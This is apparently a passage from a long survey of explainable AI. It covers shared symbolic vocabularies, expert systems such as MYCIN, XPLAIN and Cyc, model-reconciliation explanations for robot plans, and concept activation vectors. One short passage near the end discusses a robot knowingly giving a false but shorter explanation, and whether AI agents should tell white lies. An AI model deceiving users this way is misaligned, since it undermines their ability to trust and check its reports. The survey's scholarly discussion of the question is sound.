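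How well words work also depends on what both sides can perceive. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teachers who demonstrated a task with teachers who explained it in a chat, under different visibility conditions. Explanations conveyed more precise information when they succeeded, but they relied far more on teacher and learner perceiving the same things. A person and a neural network may have little perception in common, so it makes sense to keep demonstrations available alongside the symbols.

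Some skills are hard to put into words in any vocabulary. Lenat and Marcus (2023) generally have great faith in explicit knowledge, but in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* they concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people coin terms even for mostly tacit activities, and basketball players do talk about the "pick and roll". But knowing the name of a manoeuvre doesn't enable a beginner to perform it. Similarly, the word "softer" only adjusts a movement that the robot can already make. The overload argument is therefore strongest for tasks such as lending, where people have explicit rules, and weakest for tasks such as cycling. Kambhampati and colleagues largely accept this, saying that comparing clips is possible for both kinds of task but very cumbersome for the explicit kind.

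### Do people understand the same symbols?

The argument also assumes that people already understand certain symbols, but they may understand them differently from one another. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 1,800 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing.

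The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who answered alike, and found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. On most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the true figure was.

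People who disagree about these odd questions can still talk about finches. A second experiment gives a better idea of which words would cause trouble. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. A lender's vocabulary would contain both sorts of word. Anyone can check the records to see whether an applicant missed a payment, but a bank manager and a freelance musician might apply "unsteady work" to quite different people without realising it. The lender could define the term, but applicants would then have to learn the definition, and the interface was meant to use symbols they already knew.

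### What the interface needs

Somebody first has to collect the concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest taking them from users, developers, existing databases and documents about the subject, and sharing them between systems to spread the work of collecting them.

Each concept then needs a grounding that should match how users apply the word. One method is to have people label examples as fitting the concept or not, then train a model called a classifier on those examples to detect the concept. For common objects, ready-made software may be enough. In EXPAND, a system from the same research group, a person training a network names the objects that matter to a decision, and object-detection software finds them in the image. The person doesn't have to mark the regions by hand, and the network still works with pixels and builds its own representations.

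Any learned grounding makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can be serious when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 applicants in every 100 have unsteady work, and a classifier correctly classifies 90 per cent of those who have it and 90 per cent of those who don't. It labels nine of the ten as having unsteady work, but also nine of the other 90. Half of the people it gives that label therefore have steady jobs, and a letter telling them that their unsteady work counted against them would be false. Kambhampati and colleagues want methods that allow for such errors or let users correct them.

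The vocabulary will also have gaps. For example, the network may have learned to penalise seasonal income, but nobody has supplied that concept. If no combination of the available concepts explains a refusal, the system can infer that a concept is missing, as the group's explanation program does. It could then highlight the relevant part of the application and prompt the user to name it.

A gap in the vocabulary is harder to notice when the system is interpreting what a person does. If a loan officer turns down several seasonal workers, the system may wrongly infer that the officer objected to their debts, because debt is the nearest concept it has. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that the system always remain somewhat uncertain about such interpretations. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that a system can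 make systematic mistakes if it infers people's values from their actions but ignores the concepts they are using. The paper proposes inferring the concepts and values together, and reports an experiment in which people reasoned about others in a similar way.

More broadly, Kambhampati and colleagues want the system to keep a model, written in the shared vocabulary, of what its user expects it to do. When the system does something unexpected, an explanation updates the user's expectations. Users can also update the system by giving it advice.

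### Sun's traffic light

Kambhampati and colleagues take no position on whether machines will need to reason in symbols. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects machines to do so less and less, while people need symbols more. Sun starts from the Compression Principle, the idea that every computational model simplifies reality and that explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for the information the model leaves out. From this Sun derives the Modeling–Reasoning Trade-off, the idea that the richer a model is, the less explicit symbolic reasoning it needs afterwards.

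Sun describes symbols as interfaces rather than intelligence, and the main example is a road junction. A human driver cannot track every vehicle and pedestrian, so a traffic light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green, and the driver reasons from the colour. If all the vehicles were autonomous, exchanged information and predicted each other's paths, they could work out whether it was safe to go without the light. But a pedestrian could not inspect the vehicles' representations, and a city council could not write laws about them. The light might therefore remain for people, whose memory and attention would be no better than before.

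Sun says that reasoning can compensate for missing information, but also that no reasoning can recover a distinction once a symbol has erased it. The two claims seem compatible, because reasoning can derive what a simplified description implies but cannot restore what it omits. From the applicant's debts and income, a clerk can work out that rule 2 applies, even if nobody wrote this on the form. If the form said only "heavy debts", the clerk could not work out how much the applicant owed.

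This loss can leave the reason for a decision out of its explanation. The applicant owes £18,000, and her sister, whom the lender approved, owes £10,000. If the shared vocabulary uses "heavy debts" for both amounts, an explanation in those terms cannot include the difference that decided their cases. A finer vocabulary would fix this example, but people would have more terms to learn, and symbols are useful to people largely because there are few of them.

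Sun supports the trade-off with a historical pattern rather than a measurement. Machine translation and computer vision once depended on rules and features that people wrote by hand, and learned models have replaced most of these. Some recent systems do not fit the pattern. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly combine language models with programs, tests and verification software. These systems have very rich models but also use explicit symbols. Sun says that machines will keep using symbols wherever they bring a computational advantage, but this exception makes the prediction hard to test. The argument for symbols as interfaces holds whether or not the prediction is right, because it depends on human limits.

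During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. But they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the delays added to the congestion. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reported on videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars coped with the loss of one symbol by falling back on another convention that people had designed, though this doesn't refute Sun, whose imaginary junction has no human drivers.

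### Clear signals and misplaced trust

Sun expects symbolic interfaces to help people trust machines as well as understand them. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested both with a very simple symbol, a band of light on a driverless car. They told participants that the light meant the car was giving way. In a room-sized simulator, participants stood at the edge of a virtual road and decided whether to cross in front of an approaching car. Participants reported better understanding and more trust, and stepped out sooner, when a car gave way with its light on than when it gave way without the light.

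For the first 36 trials, the light was accurate. On the 37th it came on, but the car kept going at 30 miles an hour. Of the 53 participants in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car passed. (The researchers had excluded seven others who kept walking out in front of cars that were not stopping.) Average trust dropped to around 2 on a ten-point scale, then recovered quickly. When the light failed again on the last trial, five people were on the road.

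Participants understood the symbol, but some would have done better to ignore it and watch the car's speed. The experiment used a simulator with a single car, so we cannot infer from it how often this would happen on a real street. But it shows that a symbol can improve communication and increase trust without making that trust warranted, which also requires the symbol to be true. The six steps of the lingua franca argument support easier communication, but they do not guarantee that what the system communicates will be true.

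Sun relaxes the requirement further, arguing that explanations need not reproduce every internal computation because their main purpose is to help people understand, predict and trust a system. Leaving steps out is reasonable, but people can also come to trust a system because of a false explanation, such as the missed payment cited in the lender's letter.

Shared symbols at least give people something to check. A loan applicant who is told that she missed three payments can look at her bank statements, whereas she can do nothing with an activation of 1.28. The statements would show whether she missed the payments, but not whether the network refused her because of them.

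### Should the system itself reason in symbols?

A system that made its decisions by reasoning in the shared symbols could explain them by showing that reasoning. Lenat and Marcus argue for such a system. They list 16 capabilities that a general AI needs if people are to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences, and the first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic facts and rules, and to find out where each of these came from. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but think it is right for decisions about health or money.

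Their model is Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing common sense down in formal logic. They give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc's method can combine rules such as these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
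- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. These steps also explain why it reached that conclusion. Because the rules have exceptions, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

This kind of explanation takes a lot of human labour and computing time. Cyc has tens of millions of rules, which took about 2,000 person-years to write. Reasoning is also very slow in a logic that can express nearly everything people say. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 faster, specialised methods.

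Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often lacks the knowledge it needs and handles language less well than chatbots, so they propose combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's statements and supply the missing explanations. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases and searched for causal chains that could explain them. Some chains implied further symptoms, which the researchers could look for in patients' records. This is a good way to test whether a link is real, but it justifies another system's conclusion without explaining how that system reached it. The combined system would therefore offer Cyc's faithful explanations only where Cyc did the reasoning itself.

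Nirenburg and colleagues also want explicit knowledge inside the system, but only for some of its work. They hold that a system must understand what it is doing before it can truly explain it, and that this understanding requires a high-quality knowledge base. In their demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots to find his lost keys. The lead robot's plan requires it to know what the lost object is, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. It knows only that it is looking for keys, so it asks Danny for the rest. On-screen panels show the plan, the unmet requirements and the reasoning in English. When the robot finds the keys, it tells its partner they are north of the couch, but tells Danny they are behind it.

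The panels show the knowledge that the robots used to choose their actions, so anyone can see why a robot asked its questions. They leave out whatever the robots do by machine learning. This hardly matters for movement, but it may matter for recognising objects. If a robot's vision software mistook a bottle opener for the keys, the panels would show that the robot had seen keys and reported them, but not why the software made the mistake.

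Even a fully formal result can have this problem. Chiatti and colleagues treat reasoning and interfacing as separate properties of a system, and one of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and users can supply it with lemmas, the intermediate results on which a proof builds. But a neural network chooses which lemmas to propose, and AlphaProof cannot explain those choices. A mathematician can therefore be sure that the theorem is true without knowing why the program took that approach.

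## Did AI systems built from explicit rules explain themselves well?

AlphaProof's unexplained choices come from a neural network, but in the 1970s and 1980s researchers built AI systems from explicit rules, without neural networks. Experts supplied the rules in their own vocabulary, and the systems could print any rule they had used. If shared symbols were enough to make a system understandable, people should have understood these systems easily.

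### The Advice Taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it things in formal logic. They would need to know almost nothing about how it worked. He thought a program could learn something only if people could also tell it to the program, and language was the only way he knew to express an abstract idea.

In his example, someone sitting at a desk wants to get to the airport. The program has premises such as these:

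- I am at the desk, and the desk and my car are at home.
- Home and the airport are both in the county.
- I can walk between any two places at home.
- If I am at the car, I can drive it between any two places in the county.

The program deduces, in steps anyone can follow, that walking to the car and then driving will bring me to the airport, so it tells me to walk to the car.

When McCarthy presented the paper at a conference in 1958, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called it half-baked. He asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few it needed, and whether calling a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy replied that the example was only meant for studying this kind of reasoning, and that practical problems would need a more complex model. The deduction is also incomplete as an explanation, because it shows that the advice follows from the premises but not why the premises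 include cars and leave out taxis.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

McCarthy's paper described a program that nobody had written yet. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a working program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism that was making the patient ill, by looking for rules that could reach a conclusion about it. Each condition in those rules became a new goal. If MYCIN had no rules for a condition, it asked the physician. It recorded the goals and the rules that connected them in a "history tree", which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. A physician who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the next goal up the tree and the rule that led to it. Typing HOW showed the steps below a conclusion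 in the tree. The rules combined only 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could print any rule in English.

In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, MYCIN printed rule 037 and a statement that the answer would help determine the organism's category. MYCIN had already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" (scored as 0.8) that the organism belonged to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae.

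The physician typed WHY again, and MYCIN replied that it would use the category in rule 003 to identify the organism. The physician then asked how MYCIN had established the condition about oxygen, and it cited rule 027. When the physician asked the same about the staining test, MYCIN replied, "You said so," and gave the number of the question the physician had answered.

These explanations were faithful because they came from the same rules and records that had produced the questions. But they did not cover the whole program, because the procedure for choosing drugs was originally ordinary program code, which the explanation routines could not read. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, William Clancey, then a doctoral student, worked on turning the procedure into rules so that the routines could read it.

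### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a young child. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

The reason is that tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. None of this was in MYCIN, so it could print the rule but not justify it. A physician who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when the infection might kill the child, because black teeth then matter less. The lender's rule about debts likewise includes no reason for setting the limit at 40 per cent.

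When Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that the rules left out the strategy for making a diagnosis and the medical causes (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article). For example, one rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether children were alcoholics, but a reader could mistake it for medical evidence. It worked only because it came before the alcohol condition, and nothing in the rule explained the order.

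MYCIN also tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. This was the true reason for the program's behaviour, but it would not teach a student why a doctor should ask about alcohol first.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had stated what to do, but their reasons remained tacit, or they had never needed any. Writing a rule in familiar words therefore did not guarantee that anyone involved could explain it.

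It is also hard to know where a justification should stop. Justifying the tetracycline rule quickly leads into chemistry, and one could always ask for more detail. Clancey observed that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as not wanting black teeth. An explanation can also be useful without being true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, and they kept using this idea after biologists had discredited it.

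Clancey later put more weight on the people using a system. In 1993 he wrote that being a "glass box" was a relation between a system's design and the practices of a community, not a property of the system alone. A specialist in infectious diseases, for example, might recall the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule, whereas Clancey, a computer scientist, had to go and find it.

### Two attempts to add the reasons

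Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes how they and their colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, separating the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. The strategy consisted of general rules that mentioned no particular disease, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." If the program suspected bacterial meningitis, it would look up which organisms people had listed as unusual causes and investigate those. It could then explain its questions by stating the general principle behind them. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, points out that such principles are useful in teaching because they apply to other cases.

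Untangling the old rules took many hours of consulting the people who had written them. In 1993, Clancey described another disadvantage of the change. When designers replace a rule of thumb with the exact conditions for using it, the program needs more information and may fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

For the medical causes, Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For example, its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weak. However, he did not think a program should necessarily diagnose this way. Many of the steps cannot be observed, and experts usually go straight from the evidence to a likely diagnosis, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A good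 justification may therefore describe reasoning that neither the expert nor the program went through.

William Swartout, at MIT, wanted justification to be part of the process of creating a program. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a user asking why the program needed the patient's blood calcium level. The program's answer was that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Its descriptions of its own steps also included bookkeeping, such as adding a disease to a list, which was likely to confuse physicians.

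Swartout compared the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had known why calcium mattered, but the program worked without that knowledge, so they had left it out. His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advisory program itself and kept a record of its reasons. People gave it two kinds of knowledge:

- Facts about causes. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and lead to ventricular fibrillation, which is life-threatening, and so can too much digitalis.
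- General methods. If a condition causes a danger that the drug also causes, check for the condition and reduce the dose if the patient has it.

XPLAIN matched the method to the facts and wrote an instruction to check potassium and lower the dose if potassium was low. When a user later asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could answer with the facts and the method. If the program then prompted for the calcium level, XPLAIN gave a shorter explanation that mentioned the similarity between the two cases.

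Supplying the reasons behind the program's rules also helped correct a medical error. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that the old program treated myxoedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. When the disease did not fit the general method, Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that it actually slows the kidneys' removal of the drug. The old program had accurately reported that it was reducing the dose for myxoedema, but that report would not have revealed the mistake.

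XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the old program but not all of it, and its justifications were only as good as the facts people gave it. It also did nothing about misunderstood words. In informal trials in 1979, the old program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, and the user was unsure whether this included function that was abnormal but not changing. Both used the word "stable", but Swartout had to explain to the user what the program meant by it.

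### What physicians said they wanted

Physicians apparently did want explanations. In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe published a survey of 146 physicians in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The respondents rated 15 possible requirements for an advisory system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives the average ratings for six of these requirements.

| The system should... | Average rating |
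|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Physicians rated explanation the highest of all 15 items. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. The physicians did not demand perfection, but nobody asked them to choose between a system that explained itself and one that was right more often.

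The sample was also unusual, because 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, only 41 per cent of those who received the questionnaire. The survey recorded what physicians thought they would want, so it could not show whether explanations would help them decide when to follow the advice.

MYCIN gave explanations and was accurate, but it never went into routine use. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that it did better in tests than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell it to doctors, some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not recognise its own limitations.

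In McCarthy's example, if a physician entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not death, so its explanation could not have mentioned the danger. McCarthy expected a physician to notice the omission. He was unsure whether a program in such a narrow field needed common sense of its own, but thought many other programs clearly did.

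### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Douglas Lenat had a plan for supplying it. In 1984 he started Cyc, which became the largest attempt to put common sense into rules. Lenat (1995) gave some examples of what Cyc had to contain:

- Nobody can eat while asleep.
- A person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

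Lenat thought such statements were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because writers assume that readers already know them, so people would have to enter them. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much.

In an essay that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu puts the actual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or less than $7 a statement. The labour matched Lenat's higher estimate, but the number of statements was 60 times his estimate. Lenat had also predicted that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments, but according to Liu, this never happened.

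Cyc was used in some projects, such as the one with the Cleveland Clinic, but commercial work came slowly. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready after 31 years.

People still disagree about what Cyc achieved. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and partly blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, acknowledges that many people dismiss Cyc but credits Lenat as the first to try really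 hard to make symbolic AI work.

Cyc failed as a route to general intelligence, judged by Lenat's own prediction. Its explanations may still be good, and Lenat and Marcus stress that people can audit every step. But few outsiders have been able to test this. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system. Even if its rules were readable, Cyc was a black box in Rudin's second sense to anyone without access, because its owner kept it secret.

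Lenat also underestimated what AI systems could learn from text. Language models have learned from ordinary writing that half a table is not a table, without anyone entering that as a rule. They can also explain why young children should not take tetracycline, which MYCIN could not do. But a physician using MYCIN could find out exactly which rules led to its advice, while a language model's answer comes with no such record.

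## Can a system that does not use our concepts be explained in them?

MYCIN could explain its questions because it had rules to print. A neural network has no such rules, but a second program might still work out a few correct rules about the network's task and state them in the user's words. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that does this for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. The program only needs to be able to run the agent's internal model of the task like a simulator, putting the model in some state, trying an action and seeing what happens.

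### Why not walk through the skull?

Their main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent starts on the top platform of a room and has to reach a key. It plans to climb down to the lowest floor, jump over a skull and go on to the key. The user asks why it doesn't just walk left instead of jumping. The program answers such questions by showing that the user's alternative either fails or costs more than the agent's plan.

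Running the model shows that walking left fails at that point but gives no reason in words, because the model represents each moment of the game as 256 numbers from the console's memory. The user supplies the words by listing concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". The researchers train a classifier to detect each concept in the model's states. The program also adds the opposite of each concept, such as "no skull on the left".

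It then looks for a missing precondition, which is something that has to be true for the action to work but was false when the action failed:

1. List every concept that was absent when the action failed.
2. Start from a state in either plan, make some random moves, and try the failed action in the state that results.
3. If the action works there, strike out every listed concept that is absent from that state, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
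4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of samples. Any concept still on the list may be the missing precondition.

Suppose four concepts were absent when walking left failed: "no skull on the left", "skull on the right", "on the top platform" and "holding the key". Here are five invented samples.

| Sampled state | Does walking left work? | Concepts still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On the top platform, no skull nearby | Yes | No skull on the left; on the top platform |
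| 2. On the lowest floor, skull on the left | No | No change |
| 3. On the lowest floor, just past the skull | Yes | No skull on the left |
| 4. On the top platform, against the left wall | No | No change |
| 5. On the lowest floor, holding the key | Yes | No skull on the left |

The program therefore outputs that walking left failed because the action requires no skull on the left. It does not use samples 2 and 4, since an action can fail for many reasons. In sample 4 walking left fails because of a wall, so the absence of a skull is necessary for the action but not sufficient.

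If the user had never supplied a concept for a skull on the left, sample 3 would have emptied the list. An empty list means the vocabulary is incomplete, and the program reports this instead of giving an explanation.

### Costs and confidence

The user might also suggest attacking the skull, an action that the researchers added to the game for illustration. This would work but cost far more than the agent's whole plan, which costs 20. To explain why, the program looks for a concept that guarantees a high cost. Suppose that attacking costs 500 when there is a skull on the left and 1 otherwise. The lowest attack cost among sampled states on the lowest floor is 1, so being on that floor does not guarantee a high cost. Among sampled states with a skull on the left, the lowest is 500. The program therefore answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

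It does the same for every step of the user's plan and adds up these minimum costs. At first it uses one concept per step, and tries combinations of concepts only if the total does not exceed the cost of the agent's plan. The total can't be higher than the actual cost of the user's plan unless the samples missed a lower-cost case.

A single mistake by a classifier can rule out the true precondition. This happened with some of the less accurate classifiers, so Sreedharan and colleagues gave each concept a probability of being the precondition and dropped it only when that probability fell below 1 per cent. The probability depends on how common the concept is, because a true precondition is present every time the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present only as often as it is elsewhere.

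Suppose a concept starts with an even chance of being a precondition and is present in 20 per cent of all states. If the action works once while the concept is present, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.83. If the concept is present in 99 per cent of states, the same observation raises it only to 0.503. The absence of a skull is very common, so seeing it again when an action works is only weak evidence that the action requires it.

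In the experiments, the program's confidence in its explanations was only about 0.5 for three failed actions in the game's first room, and 0.86 for one in another room. It still named the right concept all four times, because it had eliminated the others. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest withholding explanations whose confidence is below some threshold, but a threshold of 0.6 would have withheld three of the four correct explanations.

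### What the studies measured

The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. They also tested the program on two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Six graduate students played one version and suggested 25 concepts, and seven played the other and suggested 38. These counts exclude a few descriptions that the researchers discarded because they couldn't understand them. Scripts then labelled the training examples, and the resulting classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate on average. With these classifiers, the program found the expected explanation in every test. Classifiers trained on examples labelled by hand would probably be less accurate, especially for concepts that people apply differently from one another.

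In the first user study, 19 of 20 participants found an explanation that named the missing precondition more useful than a plain statement that the action had failed. When the explanations were about costs, 16 of 20 preferred the one that used concepts to a list of each action's exact cost. An appendix gives this figure as 14, which would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5. A few wanted to know more about the game, such as which actions would have worked.

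A second study used a version of Sokoban in which players have to turn on a switch before they can push the box. If participants pushed too early, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition in words, and the other saw an AI agent's saliency map of the screen, which highlighted the switch.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time (seconds) | Average steps |
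|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 23 | 44 | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 | 53 |

This is a large difference, but the comparison was uneven because the words gave players the rule they had broken, while the map only showed them where to look. Participants played the game themselves, so the study measured how well they understood the puzzle, not an AI system. All participants in both studies were graduate students, and neither study measured trust.

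### Correcting what the user believes

*Bridging the Gap* assumes nothing about what the user already believes. The earlier *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from those beliefs. It argues that a plan needs explaining when it isn't the best one according to the user's understanding of the task. The explanation should correct that understanding with as few changes as possible until the plan does look best, an approach the paper calls model reconciliation.

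Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who asks Fetch to carry a block may wonder why it tucks its arm first. Her picture of the robot lacks three facts:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The program starts from her understanding and searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one that works. Here the first fact is enough, because once it is added, every workable plan must include tucking the arm.

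Such a short explanation may fail once she learns more. If she later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the robot's plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can undermine.

The robot could instead do what the user expects. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2020) gives the example of a robot searching a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside. Rubble blocks the shortest route on the commander's map. The robot can clear the rubble and go the expected way, or take another route and report only that the path is blocked. A second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) compared these options in a mock search and rescue. The robot's best plans had an average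 cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the human's map. Plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16.

In the same study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every plan they saw was workable, so the study couldn't show whether they would have stopped trusting a robot whose plans were unworkable.

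Model reconciliation normally allows only corrections that match the robot's own model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that without this restriction, a robot could knowingly give a false explanation because it was shorter or easier to understand. In one of its scenarios, a single false explanation would satisfy a teammate when communication is limited. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) are unsure whether we want AI agents to tell white lies, even though people do.

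### Finding a concept inside a classifier

An image classifier makes a single decision, so it has no failed actions to examine. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for the user's concept in the network's activations instead. Suppose that we want to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has three steps:

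1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Record the activations that both sets produce in one layer of the network, and find the flat boundary that best separates them. The direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture of a zebra, work out whether a slight shift of its activations in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

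We can try this on the lender's toy network, whose output is (1.5 × unit A) − (1.0 × unit B) − 0.5. Suppose the lender collects applicants with and without unsteady work, and the direction between the two groups is (0.8, −0.6). Moving in that direction changes the output at a rate of (1.5 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × −0.6) = 1.8. This rate is positive and the same for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, which suggests that the network penalises unsteady work.

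But the network receives only income, debts and missed payments, so it has no data on anyone's work. If applicants with unsteady work tend to earn less and owe more, the direction will reflect those differences instead. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem with concept activation vectors, in which a concept's score includes the effects of other concepts that tend to occur with it. Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and rejecting concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. This wouldn't help the lender, because the link between unsteady work and income isn't due to chance.

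The scores can also be unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes findings that the direction for a concept can vary with the layer, the set of examples and where in the picture the concept appears. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to how the score counts pictures. A picture counts fully if the concept raises the output even slightly, and not at all if the concept lowers it slightly, so a small change in the direction can change the score a lot. They replace this sudden jump with a gradual transition.

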